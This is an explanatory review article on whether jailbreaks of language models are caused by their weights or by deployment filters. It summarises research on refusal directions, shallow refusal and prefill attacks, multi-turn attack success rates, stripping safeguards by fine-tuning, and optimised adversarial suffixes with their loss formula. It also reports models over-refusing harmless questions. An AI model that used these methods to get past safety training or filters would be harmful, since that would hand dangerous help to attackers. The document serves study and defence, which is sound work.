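# Whether Jailbreak Vulnerabilities Lie in a Model's Weights or in Its Deployment

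## What a jailbreak is and where its cause could lie

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Most of the targeted systems run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud, and they add further checks around the models. Attackers usually type jailbreaks into the same chat window as everyone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is also the system's main user.

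The cause of a jailbreak could lie in the model's weights or in its deployment layer. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, which determine how it responds to any input. The deployment layer, or wrapper, is everything the provider puts around the weights, including filters, standing instructions, access rules and monitoring. Where the cause lies affects how much one company's repair can solve. If jailbreaks work because of a gap in one company's filter, closing the gap may be enough, but if they work because of a training method that the whole industry shares, a company that blocks one in its own product leaves its competitors open to the same attack. Governments already act on reports of jailbreaks. In June 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded, a reported jailbreak led the US government to issue an export-control directive that took Anthropic's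 model Claude Fable 5 offline.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user of a commercial chatbot types a request that the provider forbids. The provider may have safeguards that apply before any AI is involved, such as requiring an account or limiting the number of messages. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) treats the interface where these safeguards apply as the first of five layers that can hold safeguards. An input filter comes next. It is often a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful.

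If the request passes, ordinary software assembles the text that the model will process. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the provider or app builder. The conversation so far and the new request come next. Markers between the parts show which came from the developer, which from the user and which from the model, and the pattern of these markers is called the chat template. The model receives all of this as a single run of text.

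The model then uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. This computation contains no list of banned topics, and the model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. An output filter then checks the draft and may replace it with a refusal. The provider can later search its records for accounts that keep probing the system and suspend them.

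Researchers disagree about where the model ends and the wrapper begins. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, classes system prompts as model-level defences, along with safety training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also puts system instructions in the model layer. They arguably belong to the wrapper, because a provider can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, but the weights determine how much effect the prompt has. Willison describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, on how models tell one speaker's text from another's. The models relied more on the style of a passage than on the marker around it. When the researchers reworded their attack texts so that they no longer resembled a model's own reasoning,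 the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that drew the forbidden behaviour) fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would take the two versions to mean the same. A model can therefore treat someone else's text as its own even when the provider has got the template exactly right.

Prompt injection, the subject of that paper's title, is a related problem that people often confuse with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety behaviour built into the model itself. For example, an email containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant that reads the inbox is a prompt injection. Its victim is the assistant's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The two can overlap. NIST notes that an attacker may inject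 a jailbreak to override a system prompt. Willison's definition also places jailbreaks inside the model, which would settle the question of cause before anyone had examined a case. The broader definition, under which a jailbreak defeats a whole system, leaves that question open.

### How a model keeps an ability it refuses to use

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection, and so learns chemistry, programming, dozens of languages and many ways of encoding text. Developers then train it to follow instructions. Refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, comes late and uses far less material than pretraining. In a common version, human raters score the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

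That procedure doesn't remove the model's knowledge of chemistry. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) says that models today usually learn most of their capabilities during pretraining, and that later training only draws them out and streamlines them. Refusal training adds another learned response to the same weights, making refusal the likely continuation for inputs like those in the training examples. If an input differs enough from those examples, the model may still use the capability without refusing.

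### Three positions

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) bases the best-known explanation of jailbreaks on this gap. It names two causes, both in training. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can add demands about the form of an answer that are harmless in themselves but rule out most ways of refusing. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does. A model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding even though the request resembles nothing it learned to refuse.

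To test the idea, they ran 30 attack methods, including a control that simply repeated the request, against OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set was 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted an on-topic answer as a success whether or not it was accurate. Plain requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. The strongest combination of techniques succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, and it did about as well on 317 other requests the team had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one attack worked on each model for every one of the 32 requests.

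The controls are more informative than the attacks' success rates alone. An attack that dictated how the answer should open worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the dictated opening. Another, which ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal, worked on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed its instructions. One would expect these results if competing objectives caused the failures. For mismatched generalization, comparing models is more useful. Encoded requests drew harmful answers from GPT-4 34% of the time and from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 3% of the time, mostly because GPT-4's greater ability let it understand text that the weaker model could not.

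Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training and that larger models would not fix them. Their argument about competing objectives is based on the mathematics of training. The objective used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards answers that raters prefer, but it also penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Training therefore has to trade safety off against the other terms in the objective, even if it goes exactly to plan.

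That argument is strong, but the test behind it was indirect. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see the commercial models' weights or training data, so they inferred an internal cause from how the hosted systems behaved. NIST has since adopted the two causes in its classification of attacks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for the second, from attacks that fail individually but succeed when combined. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

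A different view holds that it is a mistake to look for safety in the model at all. The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a phishing email is malicious because of the web page it links to, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse all emails. They conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar split between professions. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, whereas work on the most advanced AI tends to assess the model apart from any particular use.

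The essay supports only limited conclusions about jailbreaks, because Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse that needs no jailbreak and call jailbreaks "potentially fixable". They also allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful whatever the user intends. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement depends on how much of the harm is visible in the text. Refusal training can help when a request reveals its purpose, but when a harmless purpose and a harmful one would produce the same words, neither better weights nor a better filter reading those words can tell them apart, and the context has to come from outside the request.

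The third position is that a successful jailbreak has causes in several layers at once. Dung and Mai explain it with the Swiss cheese model, a standard picture in accident research, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Engineers call the corresponding strategy defence in depth. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers as adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that the major laboratories are converging on it. On this view, the important question is whether the holes in different layers tend to fall in the same place.

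### Multiplying the layers

A simple model makes that question precise:

chance of success = share passing the input filter × share the model answers × share the output filter misses

Suppose a hypothetical system faces 1,000 jailbreak attempts. The input filter lets 5% through, or 50. The model answers 80% of those, or 40. The output filter misses 10% of the harmful answers, so 4 reach the user. The overall success rate is 5% × 80% × 10% = 0.4%.

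The last figure, 10%, is the weak point. A company would get 10% by testing its output filter on harmful answers in general, but the filter in this system only receives answers to requests that have already got past the input filter. If the same disguise works against both filters, the output filter stops none of these answers. The last share becomes 100%, and the result is 5% × 80% × 100% = 4%, or 40 answers out of 1,000, the same as with no output filter. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten protections each fail 10% of the time. Together they let through one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together.

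Real layers probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read a disguised request will probably not read an equally disguised answer either. *HarmBench* relays a related warning that a jailbroken model can help its user get the answer past the output filter. Some designs also make one layer depend on another. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design in which a classifier decided which requests needed defending against. The classifier missed 116 of 300 harmful requests. The final design sends every response to a reviewer, but the reviewer is the same model that wrote the response, with the same weights and possibly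 the same blind spots.

Adding filters can make a system refuse more harmless requests, which the formula leaves out because it covers only harmful ones. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), researchers put an OpenAI classifier before and after a safety-trained Llama model. The system refused noticeably more harmless questions, and an automated attack that keeps rewriting its request still succeeded more than half the time.

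The shares also depend on who is attacking and how often. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, 250 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 4%, 25 attempts would give about the same chance. Monitoring helps because a provider that notices the first 20 attempts can stop the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such after-the-fact detection far easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account may leave hundreds of queries to examine. Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences based on prompting, training or filtering. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most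 of them.

For that reason, some testers instead measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it tried. But the time it needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. He attributes the increase far more to the companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training than to any general gain in the models' intelligence.

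### Four tests of where the cause lies

The formula doesn't show which layer is at fault. Cutting the share that the model answers from 80% to 8% lowers the result as much as cutting the share that the input filter lets through from 5% to 0.5%. Finding a cause requires changing a single part of the system and observing the effect, and there are four practical ways to do this.

The most direct way to test whether a jailbreak's cause lies in the weights or the deployment is to remove the deployment layer and keep the weights. Open-weight models allow this, because anyone can download their weights and run them without the developer's filters. If an attack works there, a faulty filter can't be the cause, though the same attack might still fail against a product that has filters. Researchers can't run this test on the closed models that leading companies sell. The removal is also never quite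 complete, because a chat model still needs a template, and the researcher's choice of template or system prompt can affect the result.

One can also keep the weights fixed and change what surrounds them, for instance by running the same model with and without a classifier. Any change in the attack success rate is then due to the deployment. A lower rate does not mean that the weights have become more robust, though, and outsiders usually have to take the provider's word that two products share the same weights. Other comparisons look similar but can mislead. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow class of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Here only the request varied. Companies harden models for chosen subjects through training as well as through classifiers, so either or both could explain the difference in time.

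Trying one attack on several providers' systems shows whether they share a weakness. Wei and colleagues found that a popular role-play attack succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3, while their strongest combinations of attacks worked on both. An attack that works on both systems suggests a common cause, but that cause could lie in their filters or their training, since companies resemble each other in both. If the attack fails on the second system, any layer could have stopped it. Recording only whether a system was jailbroken also leaves out how much effort it took. Davies's team jailbroke some providers' latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours.

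Finally, when a company stops a known jailbreak, the layer it changed can be a clue to where the cause lay. Claude's immunity to role-play jailbreaks is an early example. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, which would make this a repair in the weights. The model then refused even harmless requests in role-play form, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks. But the layer a company changes may not be the one at fault. A new filter can block an attack whose cause lies in the weights, and a company in a hurry has good reason to choose a filter because retraining takes longer. The company may also change several things at once or not disclose the details. And a patch that stops the reported version of an attack may not stop a reworded one, so a successful repair is weak evidence until someone has attacked the system again.

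## Open-weight models, where nothing surrounds the weights

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the only safeguards against a harmful answer are the refusal training stored in the weights and a system prompt that they can delete. Attacks on such models therefore come close to testing the weights alone.

### Cisco's test of eight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 hostile prompts with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo pursued a harmful goal through a conversation that usually lasted five to ten turns, adapting each message to the last reply. The team gave it 96 goals and five strategies, including gradual escalation, role-play and splitting a request into innocent-looking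 parts. An attack succeeded if the conversation achieved its goal, which GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% |
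| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-1B-IT | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | | 13.1% | 64.2% |

In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded from 1.7 times (Gemma) to 8.5 times (Phi-4) as often as single-turn ones, although its headline gave the range as 2 to 10 times. The tests did not isolate the effect of conversation length. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different requests, and the single-turn prompts came from a ready-made collection, while the multi-turn attacker could read each refusal and try something else. This adaptation may explain as much of the difference as length does.

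Success rates depended more on the model than on the strategy. Each of the five strategies succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time against Mistral Large-2, and between 36% and 43% of the time against GPT-OSS-20b. No model's rates varied by more than 16 percentage points across strategies, but the most and least vulnerable models were at least 56 points apart for every strategy.

Chang and colleagues attribute these differences to the developers' priorities. They note that Meta describes developers who build on Llama as "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and that Mistral acknowledged its model had no moderation mechanisms, while Google and OpenAI emphasized safety more. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from the companies' descriptions of their models, not from a comparison of how they trained them. Gemma is also a doubtful example of good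 safety training. It has one billion parameters against the Llama model's 70 billion, so it may fail to help an attacker simply because it can't do what the attacker wants. Its single-turn rate was more than double that of Phi-4 or GPT-OSS-20b, which would be surprising if its refusal training were unusually strong.

The study has other weaknesses. The team reached some models through online interfaces and did not know what guardrails, if any, the hosts had added, so a few of the rates may not describe bare weights. Cisco also sells the kind of protection it recommends. Neither point gives much reason to think the models are safer than the study found. A hidden filter would normally make the weights look safer than they are, and the rates for GPT-OSS-20b roughly agreed with OpenAI's own tests. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and outside testers attacked newer Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek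 models in 2026.

### A direction for refusal

Cisco's rates show that refusal training often fails, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the model. Two papers from June 2024 proposed explanations, and later work has confirmed parts of both and corrected other parts.

As a language model reads a request, it turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the model's representation of the text, and one can think of them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations of 13 open chat models as they read harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

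refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result is a direction in the model's activations that points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Any two groups of texts would produce such a direction, so its existence proves little. The evidence comes from experiments that altered it. When the researchers erased the direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to give the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

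The system prompt still had some influence in these experiments. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B answered 23% of the harmful requests in *HarmBench* with its default system prompt and 80% without it. For Qwen 7B the figures were 79% and 75%, so its system prompt made almost no difference. Llama-2's prompt contained explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's did not, but further tests suggested that the wording alone did not explain the gap and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general. A system prompt can apparently restore some of the resistance lost when a model is changed, if the model was trained to follow such prompts closely enough.

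Later researchers have not upheld the claim that a *single* direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, and cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that removing several directions suppresses refusal more than removing one.

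Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, explain why treating refusal as a single direction had worked so well. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to declining a question too vague to answer. Each had its own direction, and typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction left much of the other refusal intact, at roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities. But pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. It refused more harmful requests and correspondingly more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused.

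The causal result itself still holds. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that in eight models, including some from the recent Qwen3.5 family, pushing against the model's own refusal direction lowered its refusal score by 0.09 to 0.28. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed the score by at most 0.02.

All of these experiments work directly on the model's internals, which a person typing into a chat window can't do. They still bear on ordinary jailbreaks because a prompt can shift the same internal quantities. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that activity along the refusal direction drops markedly when a model processes jailbreak prompts. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its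 refusal.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used those two directions to compare three attacks on Llama and Qwen models. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both, so the model's internal representation of the prompt resembled that of a harmless one. These two patterns fit the two causes that Wei and colleagues had inferred without examining the models' internals. The persona attack looks like competing objectives, since the model detects the harm and helps anyway. The code attack looks like mismatched generalization, since the model never detects the harm in the prompt. The third attack, which automatically rewrites a request until it works, is harder to classify. It suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal direction and still succeeded,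 so the refusal direction alone can't have determined the outcome.

### Refusal in the first few words

The other 2024 explanation concerns when in an answer the refusal happens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token-by-token predictions on a set of harmful answers before and after safety training. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens but were similar after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers.

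The first few words of a response can strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. The base version of the model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. Starting its answers with standard refusal phrases reduced that share to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, and the base model had already learned that pattern in pretraining.

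One can write the probability of a harmful answer as a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Refusal training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If the second factor stays near 1, the model looks safe in ordinary tests but will continue a harmful answer once something gets it past the opening. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

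Common training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. When training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefilling the opening of an answer still works against all the major current open-weight models, although some reasoning models partly resist the generic versions of the attack. Chua and colleagues found that in the persona and rewriting attacks, the signals for harm and refusal both came back strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late to change the answer.

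### The safety gap

If refusal training mostly changes openings and a few internal directions, the dangerous knowledge should still be there. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much of it remains. The team, at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, scored each model on two things and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

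Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in this score between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

For biology, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3 models rose from about 55% at one billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and stripping the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95%. The gap between released and stripped models therefore widens with size. If every released model complied 5% of the time and every stripped one 95%, for example, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest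 model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The released versions look equally safe, so a developer who tests only those will not notice that stripping makes the larger model much more dangerous than the smaller one. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family showed the same pattern.

Llama-3.3-70B was the exception, complying with dangerous requests far more often than related models even with its safeguards in place. The same model was jailbroken in 87% of Cisco's conversations.

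The score is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may still give poor answers to dangerous open-ended ones. The test is also easy to game. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%, which makes the smallest model's 55% much less alarming, though the climb to 85% is harder to dismiss. One of the study's two stripping methods also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points but less in the larger models.

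Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, removes refusals from open-weight models. It also removes them from closed models whose providers offer fine-tuning to customers, as FAR.AI showed with versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested for this before releasing their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing open-weight models under realistic tampering among the field's unsolved problems.

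### What bare weights can prove

These results show that a model's weights are sufficient for a jailbreak, even without a fault in a filter. When someone jailbreaks a filtered product, however, the weights are not necessarily the cause.

A test on bare weights measures the share of requests that the model answers, which is only one of the three shares in the formula for a layered system. That share can be high even when the whole system lets very little through. When an attack gets through such a system, the model and the filters have all failed, and fixing any one of them would have stopped it. It is therefore true but incomplete to say that the weights caused the jailbreak. The filter may also have shaped the attack, since an attacker might disguise a request that the bare model would have answered undisguised.

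Much of the evidence also comes from people who altered the model. Erasing a direction or fine-tuning shows that the knowledge survived refusal training and was weakly protected, but not that any given prompt can reach it. Chua and colleagues partly address this by studying how prompts shift the refusal signal, but they used open models and describe the behaviour of closed ones as untested. Companies that sell closed models may train them more heavily. Open-weight models also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. Among the eight open-weight models Cisco tested, success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 26% to 93%. Even when two models share a type of weakness, the same attack text may not work on both.

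Cisco's results can also be read as being about deployment. If Meta releases Llama on the understanding that other companies will add their own safeguards, then a business that offers it to customers without any has released an incomplete product, and one could fairly call a jailbreak of that product a deployment failure. Cisco's advice to add filters and monitoring makes sense for such a business. But it doesn't help against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person has no reason to install a filter, so any fix for that case has to be in the weights.

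### Repairs made in training

Qi and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat harder to jailbreak by training it further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The rate at which the model continued a harmful answer fell from 42% to 3% when it was given the first five tokens of the answer, and from 57% to 5% when it was given the first 40. On the same harmful instructions, the success rate of an automated attack that optimises the text of the prompt fell from 37% to 18%. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

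This experiment is better evidence about causes than the failures were. There was no filter before or after, and only the weights changed, so the training must have caused the improvement. The experiment also shows how specific such repairs are. The attack that the new examples directly addressed almost stopped working, while the other still succeeded half as often as before. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the request before it answers, so that safety no longer depends on the opening words of a refusal.

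Chua and colleagues used their two directions to design a repair, training models so that the signals for harm and refusal rise together, both while the model reads a request and while it writes an answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B, with no general rise in refusals of harmless questions. A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything. One rival method cut the rate on Qwen to 2%, but the resulting model refused every harmless question in two standard tests.

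The repair worked least well against the attack that disguises a request as code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The method strengthens an existing signal, and that signal was almost absent in those prompts. The researchers also didn't test the repair against attackers who know about it, a test that most of the 12 defences examined by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues failed. Someone with access to the weights could undo the repair with about 160 harmful examples.

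Each of these methods lowers compliance, which is one of the two factors in FAR.AI's score and the one that stripping restores. Some safeguards aim to resist fine-tuning, but they too leave the harmful knowledge in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler methods, which need no fine-tuning, raised attack success against such safeguards from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. It concludes that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge. Developers also have no standard way to compare safeguards, because each team has tended to choose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) proposes a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

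The alternative is to lower accuracy by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

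*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power to only about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, whereas the safety gap gets worse with size. The models with filtered tokens also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining.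 With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone.

These models are all far smaller than leading commercial ones, and all three studies used stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage, as it would for a model with a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences but advises against relying on it alone, partly because nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities.

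Filtering the training data may not work for some harms. Knowledge of how to modify a virus sits in a fairly small body of specialised text, but other harms draw on general abilities that developers want their models to have. The categories in which Cisco recorded consistently high success rates included manipulation, misinformation and malicious code, which draw on the ability to write persuasively and to program. For requests like these, refusal training is the only safeguard in the weights.

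## Adversarial suffixes found on one model and tried on others

Outsiders can't remove the filters from a closed commercial system to test its weights alone, but they can build an attack on an open-weights model and then try it on the closed system. If the attack works there too, the two systems probably share a weakness. The attack wasn't designed around a gap in a company's filter, because the open model had no filter. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their results became the central evidence for the view that jailbreaks come from the weights.

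### Tuning a suffix on open models

An adversarial suffix is a short string, mostly gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request. The idea comes from image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it and often fools other classifiers too. People write most jailbreaks by trial and error, but a computer with access to a model's weights can search for a suffix by calculating how each candidate changes the model's probabilities.

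Zou and colleagues did not search for text that would produce one particular harmful answer. A request has many possible harmful answers, and they wanted a single suffix that would work on all requests. They looked instead for text that makes a model likely to open its answer by agreeing, on the expectation that it would then carry on. Qi and colleagues later measured the same weakness when they found that refusal training mostly changes the first few words. In symbols, the attack looks for the suffix s that makes this total as small as possible:

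L(s) = − Σₘ Σᵢ log pₘ(yᵢ | xᵢ + s)

Here xᵢ is a forbidden request, yᵢ is an agreeing first sentence of a reply to it, and pₘ is the probability that open model m produces that sentence given the request and the suffix. The logarithm heavily penalises failures. A request adds 0.7 to the total if the agreeing sentence has a 50% probability, and 6.9 if it has a 0.1% probability. A suffix therefore can't score well by working perfectly on a few requests and failing on the rest. Summing over requests favours a universal suffix, and summing over models favours one that transfers between models.

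On single open models, a suffix tuned on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and on 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the transfer test, the team tuned two suffixes on Vicuna models of two sizes and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to closed models and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

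| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

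The figures people usually cite are in the bottom row, where the attacker gets four tries at each request. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for OpenAI's models, 87.9% and 53.6%.) The 66% for Google's PaLM 2 is not comparable with the other rates. PaLM 2's answers varied from one run to the next, so the researchers checked eight answers on each try and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

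The rates also depended heavily on how the suffix was made. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, although Claude itself had not changed. Tuning the suffix for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the suffix overfit its source models. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the suffix was a poor match for the target, and a different suffix might work much better.

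### Why Claude 2 resisted

Of the 388 requests, the suffixes worked on about 340 with GPT-3.5 and about eight with Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested several reasons for such differences. These reasons have different implications for how far one company's weakness extends to others.

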